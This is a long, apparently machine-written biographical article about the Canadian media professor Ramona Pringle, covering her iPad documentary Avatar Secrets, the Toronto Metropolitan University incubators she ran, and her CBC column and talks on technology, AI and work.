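# Ramona Pringle: media professor, documentary maker and CBC technology columnist

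## How did Ramona Pringle come to make interactive documentaries?

Ramona Pringle is a Canadian media producer, an associate professor in the RTA School of Media at Toronto Metropolitan University (Ryerson University until 2022) and a technology columnist for the public broadcaster CBC. Her main work as a film-maker is *Avatar Secrets*, an interactive documentary for the iPad about what she learned from playing the online game World of Warcraft. Much of her work, from student installations to web interviews, is about how people behave towards each other when they interact through screens.

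An interactive documentary is a non-fiction work whose viewer chooses a path through the material, or adds to it, instead of watching it in a fixed order. The form has no standard look. MIT Docubase, an online catalogue of such works, includes *CIA: Operation Ajax*, a tablet app about the American-backed coup in Iran that runs on a video game engine and uses animated comic panels and a soundtrack instead of video. Transmedia means telling one story, or building one story world, across several media, each of which carries a different part. For example, a television series might have a comic book that follows a minor character through events the series never shows. Showing the same episode on television and on a phone doesn't count as transmedia. *Avatar Secrets* was an attempt to get the benefits of transmedia in a single app.

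### Film school

Pringle first trained as a conventional film-maker, earning a BFA in film and video at York University in Toronto. She then took a master's degree at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), where students build artworks and devices out of sensors, projectors and code. NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Receives Digital Trailblazer Award at the WIFT Crystal Awards* (2022) puts her in the class of 2009. She also acted in *Cinderella Man* and *Shoot 'Em Up* and hosted *The X*, CBC's pop-culture programme for teenagers, according to *Ramona Pringle*, her staff biography at Toronto Metropolitan University.

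Her thesis grew out of a class project about fear. In the first version, which Pringle described in *Paranoia*, the visitor sees a film of a woman walking alone down a dark street and can follow her. A proximity sensor tracks the visitor's distance, and if the visitor gets too close, the woman turns round, sees nobody and walks on. Some visitors kept pushing to find out what she would do next, while others backed off once she had turned round. A few who had watched somebody else behave aggressively stayed at the far end of the room and said they did not want to disturb her.

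The thesis, which Pringle also called *Paranoia*, used two screens, one in front of the visitor and one behind. Which way visitors turned, and whether they saw themselves as the threat or the person under threat, depended on what they assumed was going on. Pringle cited the film-makers Lev Kuleshov and Akira Kurosawa as models. Kuleshov showed that an audience reads different feelings into the same face depending on the shot next to it, and Kurosawa's *Rashomon* gives several incompatible accounts of one crime. Pringle also counted standing still as a decision, and a passive visitor got a complete scene that differed from the one an aggressive visitor set off.

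*Ballerina*, by Pringle and Hou, describes a gentler student piece that worked on a similar principle. The piece, based on a sculpture by Degas, projected dancers onto layers of gauze and tulle, and in one version a dancer froze back into a statue when anybody came close. A related work, *Ballerina Remix*, went to the New York Hall of Science. With the PeakMedia Collective, Pringle also made *Winter Sky*, a 24,000-square-foot video projection at the Sherway Gardens shopping centre in Toronto.

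### Digital Nation

In the year she finished at NYU, Pringle was already working on *Digital Nation*, a project of Frontline, the documentary series of the American public broadcaster PBS. Rachel Dretzin produced it, with the media writer Douglas Rushkoff as correspondent. Dretzin wanted the audience's reaction before the broadcast, whereas documentary makers normally get it afterwards. The website opened in March 2009, eleven months before the broadcast, and in *What is Digital Nation?* Dretzin invited visitors to respond to the rough cuts and raw footage her team was posting as it worked. In a statement published by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2010), Dretzin called it Frontline's first multiplatform project.

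Pringle was the interactive media producer for "Your Stories" and "Your Digital Nation", the part of the site that collected material from the public. People could send video, audio, animation or a photo collage, up to three minutes long. Teja (2009), in *Call for Submissions*, listed prompts such as whether technology makes people closer or more distant, how to parent in the age of the internet, and what happens if you unplug for a day and film it. In June 2009 the team took a recording booth to an education technology conference in Washington, so that people could contribute without owning a camera or knowing how to upload anything. Frontline's *Some new things at DN* (2009), a post signed by Pringle, describes both the booth and the questions on Twitter for people who were not there.

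Much of the job was correspondence. In Frontline's *Getting to know you* (2009), Pringle described Charlotte, a 73-year-old from Atlanta who wrote in to share a song about growing up with the radio. Pringle suggested she make a video about learning to use MySpace instead. Charlotte figured out her new camcorder and was about to mail a DVD when Pringle suggested YouTube. That led to setting up an account, then privacy settings, and then Charlotte's first online chat. They exchanged more than twenty emails. In the same post, Pringle wrote that she was less interested in the technology than in whether machines could make people more empathetic. She later built *Avatar Secrets* around more or less the same question.

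The easiest way to take part was a contest with SMITH Magazine, an online storytelling site, for six-word descriptions of digital life. Pringle offered one of her own in *Six Words on the Digital Life* (2009): "Who's the person behind that avatar?" The contest drew more than 850 entries, according to Frontline's *A Collaboration with the Public* (2010), while hundreds of people in total had shared stories with the project. Writing six words takes much less effort than making three minutes of video, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people wanted to make a film about themselves.

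It is unclear how far the public's contributions shaped the television programme. The Media Nation blog post *A crowdsourced documentary* (2009), whose author also worked for Frontline's home station, noted early on that Dretzin would have to work these contributions into the film, and not just display them beside it. Frontline's *Digital Nation* (2010), an 85-minute film first broadcast on 2 February 2010, is described as a collaboration with the site's visitors, who reacted to work in progress and posted stories online. This changed how the documentary was made, but it does not show that Charlotte or anyone like her altered the finished film. The portal, which Pringle produced, is better understood as a companion work with its own contributors.

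### Rdigitalife

By 2011 Pringle was teaching at Ryerson in Toronto. She produced and hosted *Rdigitalife*, a web interview series that started in early 2012 with the university's backing. She asked well-known people how constant connection was affecting human life. One guest was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who described technology as evolution by other means. Another, as ITBusiness.ca noted, was Barbara Pantuso, who had started a social network for neighbours after realising that she did not know who lived next door to her Manhattan apartment.

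That autumn Pringle turned the series into an installation for Nuit Blanche, Toronto's all-night art event. Scotiabank Nuit Blanche's *RDIGITALIVE* (2012) describes how participants spoke about their digital lives in a video "confessional". A VJ (someone who mixes video live, as a DJ mixes records) cut their answers together with clips of the experts, and the result played on an outdoor screen through the night. This solved, in a small way, the problem that *Digital Nation* had run into, because the public's words went straight into the film they were watching.

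### Avatar Secrets: the story and the argument

The idea for *Avatar Secrets* came out of a *Digital Nation* shoot. In the summer of 2009 the crew went to BlizzCon, a fan convention in California run by the company behind World of Warcraft, a fantasy game in which very large numbers of players share one online world. Dretzin (2009), in *BlizzCon*, was surprised to meet so many parents and professionals there. What struck Pringle was the couples. In The New York Times' *Finding real love in a virtual world* (2011), she recalled die-hard gamers holding hands and pushing baby carriages, and wondered why they were finding love when she and her successful friends were not. (A fan convention is not a great place to measure this. Two players who are a couple are likelier to make the trip than a player whose partner can't stand the game.)

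Pringle started playing in the summer of 2010, for up to six hours a night. Her character was Tristanova, a night elf priest whose main skill is healing other players. The film tells this story alongside two events in Pringle's life, her mother's illness and the end of a relationship in New York. It draws ten lessons, which it calls "secrets", from the game and gives each a chapter. The first comes early in the game, when Tristanova gets lost at level two and has to ask another player for help. The lesson is that the hard part of a quest is admitting that you can't do it alone. By the end, Tristanova can fight as well as heal.

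Some of this is not strictly documentary. Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, noted that Pringle appears in re-enactments and that the drawn scenes of her adventures in the game are fictionalised. Accounts of how she found help also differ slightly. The Times reported that she had enlisted a guide, Brent George, the animation director of a video game based on James Cameron's *Avatar*. A lost beginner turning to another player makes a better opening chapter than a producer recruiting an industry professional. Both may have happened, but the film is better taken as a memoir with rearranged scenes than as an exact record.

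World of Warcraft lets people play alone, but according to its beginner's guide, they will progress more slowly, fail at the harder challenges and miss the best rewards. Healers and fighters need each other, so players come to depend on one another, and some grow attached. Pringle thinks people depend on each other in ordinary life too, but that a culture of self-sufficiency hides it. She extends this idea to technology in general, telling Shankar in *The synergy of video games and the real world*, "We're not addicted to technology, we're addicted to each other." On this view, a person who keeps checking a phone is mostly looking for contact with other people.

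The support for this is of mixed quality. The film's best case is a couple, Alejandra and Nick, who got through the power cut in Lower Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy thanks to their online gaming community, which gave them practical help as well as companionship on a screen. In one of the interviews, the psychologist Sue Johnson argues from evolution that ancestors who cooperated survived to have descendants, and those who were built for self-sufficiency did not. Some experimental evidence suggests that what happens to an avatar can carry over into life. Dretzin, writing about BlizzCon, described work by Jeremy Bailenson at Stanford, who gave people a tall avatar in a virtual world and then had them negotiate face to face with someone of their own height. They negotiated more confidently and more successfully. But this effect on confidence doesn't show whether friendship or courage learned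 in a game lasts.

The bigger problem is generalizing from one game to all technology. World of Warcraft rewards cooperation because its designers made it that way. News feeds and solitary puzzle games have different rewards, and people have trouble putting those down too. Even if people are looking for each other, screens may give them a poor substitute. Pringle had heard this argument directly from Sherry Turkle, the author of *Alone Together*, who was a guest on *Rdigitalife*. In *Rdigitalife*, Kanji described their subject as the difference between a "connection" and a "relationship", and in her book's subtitle Turkle describes people as expecting more from technology and less from each other.

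One of the couples in the Times article could support either side. Hannah Romero, who married a man she had met in the game, said it was "pretty great" to be able to declare her love and then disappear by logging off. On Pringle's side, the game let Romero say something she might not have risked in person. A sceptic would point out that it also let her avoid waiting for the answer. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often such meetings lead to relationships that last offline, which ten chapters of memoir with selected cases can't show.

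### How the app worked

Pringle set out the design in an abstract for i-Docs 2014, a conference on interactive documentary. Transmedia normally spreads a story over several platforms, and the audience has to move between them to collect the parts. In *Going Deep*, Pringle proposed layering the parts under one touch screen, so that the viewer goes deeper into the story instead of switching to another device.

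The top layer is a ten-chapter film that mixes live action with sequences in the style of an animated graphic novel. Viewers can let the chapters play in order or touch a marked "hotspot" to open related material, such as a case study or a longer interview. The interviewees include Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet, and viewers can also skip the story and go straight to the experts. In a later version, the chapters flipped like the pages of a book to bring up the extra material. With all this material, the 2016 edition was a download of nearly 1.7 gigabytes, about a tenth of the storage on a 16-gigabyte iPad.

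The viewer controls how deep to go and when to stop, but not what happens. Tristanova gets lost and finds her courage whatever the viewer touches. That makes *Avatar Secrets* less interactive than Pringle's student work, where the woman on the screen reacted to the person in the room. The public also can't add their own stories, like the ones she had managed for Frontline. *Avatar Secrets* does keep the idea from *Paranoia* that someone who does nothing should still get a complete experience. Giving up some interactivity seems sensible for a personal story, because its ten lessons build on each other and would suffer if viewers took them in any order.

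### Money, release and reception

Pringle produced the film through her own company in association with TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster, which licensed it for the web. The Canada Media Fund and the Bell Fund, which both support Canadian screen production, helped finance the film. Playback's *TVO bows two web docs about life in the digital world* credits Michaele Jordana with creative direction, Olney Atwell with animation and Michael Derrah with illustrations.

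*Avatar Secrets* was almost certainly released in 2014. Playback's *Going beyond the App Store with Avatar Secrets* says it launched in October, on TVO's website and in the Canadian App Store, and that the trailer came out the year before. Pringle's abstract for the 2014 conference dates the trailer to September, which must mean September 2013. While the app was still in production, Shankar wrote in Ryerson's student newspaper that it would launch in spring 2014, so the launch seems to have been delayed by about half a year.

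Pringle assumed that an independent app would fail without help, so she began promoting it long before it was finished. She showed it at industry events in New York and London. Her main launch partner was Metro, a chain of free commuter newspapers, which ran stories connected with the film across Canada for ten days, starting the day before the app's release. This was an editorial partnership rather than paid advertising, which helped the budget but means the stories weren't independent coverage of the film. Ryerson sponsored a 30-second spot that ran every five minutes for four weeks on five screens around Yonge-Dundas Square in central Toronto. Apple featured the app on the front page of its Canadian store the day after release.

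Playback reported that about 2,000 people downloaded the app in the first week, but didn't say where the figure came from. That is modest for a free app with national newspaper coverage and a place on Apple's front page, though it is harder to say whether it was poor for a long personal documentary available only on iPads in Canada. Downloads also don't show whether anyone got past the first chapter. Pringle told Playback that the launch had shown her that partnerships were necessary, and that she hoped for similar ones abroad and for a place in school curriculums.

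Independent criticism is scarce. The Cult of Mac article is the closest to a review, though it draws on a telephone interview with Pringle and is partly a profile. Its writer found some of the filmed revelations "melodramatic, even schmaltzy" and Pringle's crush on her guide in the game naive, but found her emotional honesty convincing in every chapter and cared more about her journey than about the stories of people who had met through games. The other praise is on the app's store page, which quotes a few words each from *Mashable* and *The Gloss* and lists nominations for a Rockie Award in 2015 and a Canadian Screen Award in 2016. The page also describes the film "as seen in" The New York Times. The 2011 Times article is about couples who met in World of Warcraft, includes Pringle as a commentator and fellow player, and appeared more than three years before the app.

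AppAdvice's *Avatar Secrets* (2016), a copy of the app's page in Apple's store, gives a release date of 28 February 2016. This is probably the wider release Pringle had been planning, since Cult of Mac had described the app as free in Canada and coming soon to the American store. The last update listed is from June 2016. Apple may or may not still offer the app, since a third-party copy of a store page can stay online after the app is withdrawn. The 2016 description also mentions a ten-part web series, available on Vimeo and the film's website, that can be watched without an iPad.

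## What has she taught and built at Toronto Metropolitan University?

Pringle made *Avatar Secrets* while teaching at Ryerson. Since then, much of her work there has gone into programmes that help students and small companies make things of their own.

Her school, RTA, teaches media production. It is one of nine professional schools in The Creative School, alongside journalism, fashion, interior design and others. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Welcome to The Creative School* describes The Creative School as the faculty of media, design, communication and creative practice. It was called Communication and Design until about 2021. A university job advertisement put the faculty's enrolment at nearly 6,000 students.

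### What a zone does

"Zone" is Toronto Metropolitan University's word for an incubator, a programme that gives new ventures space, advice and contacts. The university has ten, according to *Richard Lachman*, its profile of the zone network's director. Students can start a project in a zone or work on someone else's. Each zone has its own rules, and the university's *Transmedia Zone* sets out the rules for the zone where Pringle started.

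A team begins by pitching to the zone, which wants more than a rough idea. It asks for something like a script, a storyboard or a demo, and takes only four or five new projects in each round. A successful team gets an adviser, who helps it set milestones and find the right people. It can also use film and audio studios, a 24-hour workspace and a downtown mailing address. After three months the team pitches again, and the team and the zone decide together whether it should stay. Teams that stay get a plan for the next six months. The first three months are free, and after that teams pay a subsidised monthly fee, but current students never pay.

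Students without a project can work part-time for a zone or one of its teams. This can be useful to the teams too. Natasha Kovacevic, a neuroscientist who founded the brain-training company Sensaride, hadn't thought of herself as someone in media production. She credited the interns and associates she found through the Transmedia Zone with improving the way her company told its story, in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Transmedia Zone celebrates innovation in creative industries* (2019). (The university also repeated, without giving any evidence, the claim that her app reverses the effects of ageing on the brain.)

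### From the Transmedia Zone to the Creative Innovation Studio

Pringle had taught at NYU's Tisch School of the Arts, according to her Toronto Metropolitan University staff page, which gives no dates. She was teaching at Ryerson by 2011. In January 2014, her biography for the i-Docs conference described her as a founding member of RTA's Transmedia Centre.

That same month, the first 11 teams moved into the Transmedia Zone, a converted video post-production space on campus. Its director was Richard Lachman, who now runs the whole network of zones. In Playback's *Tackling transmedia at Ryerson University*, RTA's chair, Charles Falzon, called transmedia "the climate change of the media industry", meaning that companies talked about it a lot but invested very little in it. One team was making a mystery for mobile phones set on real city blocks. Another was telling a story through two robots,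 which the audience could influence. Teams stayed for four months at a time and could reapply. They didn't need a business plan, and Falzon and Lachman wanted it to be safe for them to fail.

By January 2016 Pringle was an assistant professor and the zone's creative director, according to her next i-Docs biography. She was still creative director in 2017, and by June 2018 she was an associate professor and the zone's director, according to the ideacity conference. These biographies don't give the dates she got her titles. The zone grew while she was there, becoming the base for the Music Den in April 2016. The Music Den opened with three start-ups, according to blogTO's *Ryerson launches Toronto incubator for music industry* (2016). One of them, Sodatone, made a web app for talent scouts at record labels.

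The next step was to house several zones in one building. The federal government helped pay for the three-storey, 10,100-square-foot building at 110 Bond Street, according to Architects Tillmann Ruth Robinson's *Toronto Metropolitan University, Creative Innovation Studio at FCAD*. The Transmedia Zone held its first event there in June 2019, and the Creative Innovation Studio formally opened on 11 November, with Pringle as director.

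The studio brought together the Transmedia Zone, the Design Fabrication Zone, the Fashion Zone and the Music Den. It was open to students and to outside companies and researchers. By 2023, undergraduates in any program could use it from their first year, as Larkin (2023) told prospective students in *TMU Places and Spaces*.

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Creative Innovation Studio launches at Ryerson* (2019) describes guests at the launch listening to podcasts in a "den", looking at augmented reality paintings through a tablet and holding a burning flame in their hands. The exhibitors included a maker of Caribbean carnival clothing and a team of more than 30 students building a flying car for an international competition. Pringle told the guests that innovation sometimes involves new technology, but "sometimes it is all about human connection and ingenuity", which is roughly the argument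 she had been making since *Digital Nation*.

### What came out of the studio

The studio's most impressive figures come from a Toronto Life article that The Creative School paid for, *How The Creative School is transforming education for an uncertain future*, probably published in spring 2024. The article credits the studio with $194 million in revenue, 74 awards and grants, and 382 start-ups since 2019, but doesn't specify whose revenue it is.

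The $194 million is presumably the combined revenue of the companies that passed through the incubator, since a university incubator on three floors is very unlikely to have earned that much itself. That averages about $508,000 for each of the 382 start-ups, but the average may not be typical. Larkin lists Knix, which sells underwear, and Inkbox, which sells temporary tattoos, among the companies that came out of the Fashion Zone. If the total includes firms like these, a handful could account for most of it. It would also be hard to say how much of their success they owed to the zone.

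The university has published other totals for the same incubators. Saifan (2024), in *The Creative School's newest hub helps students turn their creative passion into successful careers*, counted 422 companies and projects, 1,300 jobs and more than $38 million in equity funding (money from investors in return for shares) since 2013. The 422 is hard to reconcile with the other count of 382 start-ups since 2019. That would leave at most 40 companies and projects for the six years before, and the Transmedia Zone alone took in 11 teams in its first term. Probably the 382 also goes back to 2013, or the two counts use different definitions.

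There doesn't seem to be an independent figure. A few hundred ventures plausibly went through the zones, some of them before Pringle ran the studio. The $194 million is not a good measure of what she achieved there.

### The Global Campus Studio

The Global Campus Studio, a for-credit course running since 2018, is closer to ordinary teaching. Students in Toronto work online with students in other countries to make a project. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Global Campus Studio*, the university offers the course each semester, and a partner institution abroad picks one of its own courses to run at the same time. Teachers on both sides agree on a brief. Students then develop a prototype together in an online studio, with some teaching and mentoring, and present it at a virtual conference.

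In autumn 2021, more than 100 students worked on how people might return to public places after the pandemic. *Global Campus Studio students exhibit city revitalization projects* (Ulrich, 2022) lists partners in Amsterdam, Santiago and Seoul. One team proposed a communal farm where members of the public could learn from experienced farmers. Another designed Wingmate, an app for meeting people at local businesses in Toronto and Santiago. A third designed a virtual cinema where people could hang out as avatars, a subject that must have been familiar to Pringle, who directed *Avatar Secrets*.

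Pringle, who directed the programme at the time, thinks much of what students learn comes from the difficulties. They have to deal with time zones, language barriers, bad connections and jokes that don't work in another culture, and find out how people elsewhere use media. In *Revolutionizing education* (Sykora, 2025), she distinguished translating a work for a foreign audience from adapting it. Even an accurately translated joke can leave the audience unsure why it is funny.

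Toronto Life wrote that the course had helped launch dozens of initiatives, including virtual reality concerts. "Launch" is generous, because much of what the students showed was prototypes and demos, as one would expect from a semester's work. It is harder to tell how well the course teaches collaboration. Sykora gave enrolment and completion figures for a game design course at the same faculty, but not for the Global Campus Studio, and the university doesn't seem to have published a comparison with students who did a group project in one classroom.

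### Communities Create and Future Makers

During the pandemic, Pringle created and hosted Communities Create, a series of more than 20 free online workshops where participants learned photography, comedy, podcasting or mask-making with whatever they had at home. She started it because people were anxious and cut off from each other, and she thought making things together might help. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Communities Create*, CBC Arts streamed the workshops and more than 20 people in the creative community received small grants. The grants were useful because the independent artists who hosted the workshops needed money.

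According to her speakers' agency biography, Communities Create led to Future Makers, a programme she co-founded with the City of Toronto's Creative Technology Office. The biography doesn't explain how, but the likely connection is that arts organisations had the same problem as the artists in the workshops, which was how to reach people who couldn't come in.

The university says Future Makers began in 2020, and its pilot ran in the summer of 2021. Pringle led it with Lorena Escandon, an assistant professor. The studio and the city helped arts organisations, including Pride Toronto and the Toronto Fringe Festival, apply for internships from Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit that funds student placements. The interns were supposed to help the organisations find new business models and use digital technology better.

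Aguilar (2022), in *RTA Media student helps create Toronto Fringe Festival's first-ever digital edition*, followed one of the students, Ellen Reade. Her first task was to find software for the festival's online networking event. She chose Gather, a video chat program the festival hadn't known about, in which people move around a virtual space and drift in and out of conversations. This led to the idea of an all-digital festival, with five performances that used Gather in some way, and the Fringe hired Reade to help make it. The university chose to publicise this success, so we can't tell from it how the other placements went. But Reade was around to help build what she had suggested, which is why an internship might work better than a consultant's report.

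By 2024 Future Makers had become more like a festival. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Future Makers Week Toronto 2024* (2024) lists a free exhibition of immersive art, a session on games and health care, and a presentation on Biskaabiiyaang, a virtual game in which players learn Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, to save it from extinction. Pringle moderated a panel on the future of entertainment. Sykora (2024) reported in *The Creative School's Future Makers collaborates with City of Toronto* that the event sold out.

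Its approach to AI was mostly practical. In a workshop for writers, Jason Theodor proposed using ChatGPT to brainstorm, find new storylines and dialogue, and draft pitches and grant applications. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Future Makers* describes the idea behind this: creating something means acting on an intention, which only the human has but AI can amplify. This is convincing for grant applications, which few artists would mind handing over, but less so for dialogue. A writer who accepts a line from ChatGPT has still chosen it, but from options the writer didn't think of, and after enough of these choices it becomes hard to say whose story it is.

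The rest of the programme allowed for such doubts. The exhibition dealt with the ethical and social effects of technology, including AI, and one panel discussed how AI would affect careers "from interns to execs". In July 2026 the programme's page still listed 2024 as its latest edition, so Future Makers may have been inactive since then.

### Her case for teaching entrepreneurship to everyone

Pringle wants every student to learn entrepreneurship, including those who never plan to start a company. She told Toronto Life that "it's about being a self-starter", someone who notices problems and wants to solve them. She argues that nobody can predict which jobs a journalist or an interior designer will find over a career, so a university should also teach students to cope with change and even enjoy it. In a talk on the future of learning, she argues that the mass lecture should have been replaced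 long ago, and recommends learning by doing, online courses, short credentials and lifelong education.

She also wants this teaching in the core curriculum, because not every student has time for extracurricular activities. This is probably her best argument, since a student with an evening job may never get to a zone but can take the Global Campus Studio as an elective for credit.

The definition of entrepreneurship is a weaker point. If it just means spotting and solving problems, hardly anyone will object, but a good course in documentary or interior design should already teach that. If it means building a business, requiring it of everyone is much harder to justify. The studio's published results are mostly about businesses, and they don't show whether students who went into ordinary jobs became more adaptable. Adaptability also may not be enough, since even a graduate who is excellent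 at dealing with change can struggle if there isn't enough paid work.

### Awards and present post

The university gave Pringle its President's Award for Teaching Excellence, which comes with $3,000. Her biographies date the award to either 2020 or 2021, but the ceremony was almost certainly in 2021. The university lists her in the same year's group as Linda Zhang, and Vukosavic (2021), in *Ryerson Awards Celebration honours faculty and staff*, reported that Zhang received her award at the ceremony on 29 April 2021. Some biographies call Pringle's prize the "Blue and Gold" award. This looks like a mix-up with a separate award, which went to two staff teams and a staff member that year.

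Her other main award is the Digital Trailblazer Award from WIFT Toronto, the local branch of Women in Film and Television, which she received at a gala on 6 December 2022. The film-maker Sarah Polley was another of the five honourees. Members nominate candidates and a jury of industry executives chooses among them, according to Playback's *WIFT Toronto names 2022 Crystal Award winners*. Her speakers' agency gives the year as 2023, but NYU Tisch announced the award in December 2022, so the agency must be wrong.

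Pringle no longer runs the studio. By September 2024 it had become the Creative Enterprise Hub, with more emphasis on preparing students for careers, and Saifan named Robert Ott as its director. The hub still had three zones in July 2026, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Innovation Hubs*, but the university doesn't seem to have published anything more recent about who runs it.

In late 2024 Toronto Metropolitan University listed Pringle as on leave, but still as director of the Transmedia Zone, the Innovation Studio and the Global Campus Studio. Sykora described her in February 2025 as an associate professor and an instructor on the Global Campus Studio. By August 2026 her staff page listed only the professorship, but the page is not very reliable, since it also said she was "currently" producing *Rdigitalife*, a series from 2012. Ott's appointment settles who directs the Innovation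 Studio, but it is less clear who directs the Global Campus Studio. Kim Wilson was its interim faculty lead in December 2022, and Michael Bergmann led the Toronto side of a 2025 project in which students used generative AI to make postcards of their home towns. Pringle had led the same project the year before.

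## How did she become a CBC technology columnist, and what does she tell the public?

Pringle worked with CBC before she had a column there. She hosted *The X*, and her production company made work for the broadcaster, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's directory of experts. It is less clear how she got the column.

Pringle's CBC column had started by 6 January 2016, when her i-Docs biography described it as weekly and about how technology affects human relationships. A month earlier, the Literary Review of Canada had published an essay by her. Its biography of her mentions no column and calls her "a frequent contributor to national media". Late 2015 is therefore a reasonable guess for when she started at CBC, but she could have started earlier, because short biographies leave things out and the "national media" may well have included CBC.

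She also appeared as a guest expert on a rival network, giving students tips in *Social media dos and don'ts for students*, a segment on Global News' morning programme. The segment calls her an assistant professor, so it's probably from before June 2018, by which time she had been promoted. Her biographies don't explain how she became a CBC columnist, but she probably started as a guest whom a producer liked and offered a regular slot.

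### What the job involves

A CBC columnist does a different job from a staff reporter. Nora Young, who created the technology programme *Spark* and hosted it for 17 seasons, is now a senior technology reporter with CBC's visual investigations unit, according to the University of Toronto. Reporters in a unit like that mainly uncover new information. A columnist is more likely to explain something already in the news and give an opinion on it, often alongside another job. Manjula Selvarajah is a columnist for CBC Radio's more than 20 stations and also hosts a podcast for MaRS, a Toronto innovation centre, according to *Manjula Selvarajah*, a page from the technology festival Elevate. MaRS's own page, also titled *Manjula Selvarajah*, describes her column as "syndicated", meaning that many stations carry it.

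An older weekly CBC column, by Misener, gives a better idea of the format. In *My thoughts on Shortmail and email clutter*, Misener (2011) discussed a new email service, beginning with people whose email habits Misener admired. They included the researcher danah boyd, who has all her incoming mail deleted while she is away. The column was also available as a podcast, and Misener noted that another column, on e-book piracy, was on CBC's technology website. Pringle's column probably worked in much the same way, since ideacity described it in June 2018 as a national column that ran "across multiple platforms".

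Her column seems to have broadened over time. According to her biography on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, it covers current affairs and the effects of technology on people's lives, "from work to relationships". All of this comes from biographies, most of which Pringle probably supplied herself. They list the column's subjects but not her arguments in any particular week.

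Pringle had the column from about the start of 2016 until at least 2020, but it is uncertain whether she still has it. The last dated evidence is from October 2020, when Cool Tools' *Ramona Pringle, Creator and Journalist* introduced her as a CBC tech columnist. Her speakers' agency still calls her one on a page that mentions her Digital Trailblazer Award, so the page can't be older than December 2022. But the page also says she directs the Innovation Studio, which she no longer runs, so at least part of it is out of date. After the university changed its name, Interactive Ontario, a trade association on whose board she sat, wrote that she "has been" a columnist, in a list of mostly past work. Elevate called her a journalist and didn't mention CBC.

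### Her essay and her talks

"Netflix Nation", her essay in the Literary Review of Canada, reviews *Post-TV*, Michael Strangelove's book about piracy and cord-cutting (cancelling cable television and watching online instead). Pringle called the book a powerful attempt to help people understand the change. She opened by asking whether people were paying enough attention to notice that the future of television had arrived, and whether they could do anything about it. She tends to start this way, with what people are doing, before turning to the technology.

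Her talks do the same. Their descriptions are advertisements, so they present her conclusions more fully than her reasons, but they cover far more topics than the biographies. *Beyond Bitcoin*, an undated list of ten talks, is probably from 2018, since it mentions that the oldest millennials turn 37 "this year" and people usually count millennials from 1981.

One of the ten makes the same argument as *Avatar Secrets*, that people are addicted to each other and not to technology. It adds that face-to-face contact has been declining since the 1950s, so digital devices may not be the cause, and people may be using them to find what they are missing. If the decline is real, it is hard to blame smartphones for all of it. But television also spread into homes in the 1950s, so the timing doesn't rule out technology in general, and phones could still have made an existing decline worse.

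In another talk, "The Selfie Manual", Pringle applies her interest in people to marketing. She argues that people post things that reflect how they want to be seen, partly as they are and partly as they would like to be. A film-maker who sends the same clip to every platform ignores this. A nurse, for example, might share a documentary about hospitals with colleagues but want to look less earnest in front of old school friends.

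Some of her other talks covered technologies in the news. An older page from her agency advertises an introduction to blockchain, the shared record-keeping system behind Bitcoin, which the agency says could be "the next great technology". The page also lists "AI is Everywhere", whose examples are Amazon's automated convenience stores and chatbots that deal with customers. The agency's later page omits both talks but mentions AI in talks about entertainment, education and children.

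### AI and work

Her usual talk about work starts with a forecast that robotics and AI will displace up to 40% of the workforce over the coming decades, including people in medicine, finance and journalism. OPPI's *Keynote*, the planners' announcement of her 2 October 2019 keynote to Ontario's urban planners, gives the figure as "almost half".

Neither figure comes with a source, and it is unclear which countries they cover or whether "displaced" means losing a job, changing jobs or doing the same job differently. The 40% figure appears in the list from about 2018 and is still on the agency's later page, although AI had improved greatly in between. Because the number is old and comes from promotional text, it is best not treated as an estimate of what current AI will do.

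Automating work is also different from eliminating jobs. Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, describes a case in which the number of workers needed to produce $1 million of output fell from 5.9 to 5.2, while employment grew by 35%, or 85,350 workers, so output must have grown by about half. The number of bank tellers also rose after cash machines arrived. These cases give some reason to doubt that a given amount of automation will put the same share of people out of work, but they aren't a forecast for AI. A cash machine does only one part of a teller's job, whereas a system that could do nearly all of it would leave much less for the teller to move into.

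Pringle's answer to displacement is lifelong learning. In a sponsored Toronto Life article, she said that education is "not something that you do in just four years". The article promotes The Creative School Pro, a series of short online workshops for people in the creative industries. The workshops don't require a degree, and the first two were to cover Unreal Engine, software for making games and visual effects, and production management for animation. Pringle said part of the aim is to forecast which skills will be missing in five to ten years.

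That is a slightly odd aim for someone who also calls the future "very unpredictable". Unreal Engine is also the kind of tool she says may soon be replaced. People probably need both kinds of learning, because an adaptable animator who can't use the studio's software won't get the job.

Cost is a bigger problem. A working animator can fit in a short course, but a cashier in her fifties who has to change occupation may need a year's income as well as the training. Policy Options warns that many workers will need help to adapt. The descriptions of Pringle's talks are mostly about what individuals, employers and educators can do, and don't mention who would pay for this help. This may be partly because companies that book keynotes want advice they can use, and they can't do much about unemployment insurance.

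Pringle's recent views on AI are hard to find. In October 2024 she welcomed the chance for artists to "experiment with emerging technologies" at Future Makers Week, as quoted in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Exploring the edges of creative technology, together* (2024). AI has since become much more capable, and it is unclear whether this has changed her mind about which jobs are at risk or how much retraining can help.

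### What children should learn

Her talk for parents, "Beyond the ABC's (AI, Bots, Code?!)", starts from the familiar frustration that by the time you have figured out a new tool, another one has replaced it. Pringle therefore recommends qualities that should outlast any particular tool: creativity, empathy, adaptability, resilience and, perhaps most important, curiosity and a desire to learn. She wants to demystify AI so that children can have it in their "tool box – and toy box".

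OPPI supported a similar point with a World Economic Forum figure that 65% of children entering school will work in jobs that don't exist yet. Nobody can check this until the children have had careers, and the answer will depend on what counts as a new job, such as whether podcast editing is different enough from radio editing. OPPI's announcement concluded that "the future is unknown", which is an odd conclusion to draw from such an exact figure. Pringle's advice doesn't depend on the figure. If work is changing in ways that are hard to predict, it makes sense to raise children who can cope with change, whatever share of them end up in new jobs.

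It is harder to say how a parent or school would do this. Children mostly become curious about something in particular, such as dinosaurs or how to beat a level in a game, and learn to persist by getting stuck on it. A lesson in adaptability alone might not teach much. So her advice is a better argument for leaving room for questions in ordinary subjects than for replacing those subjects.

### Four useful things

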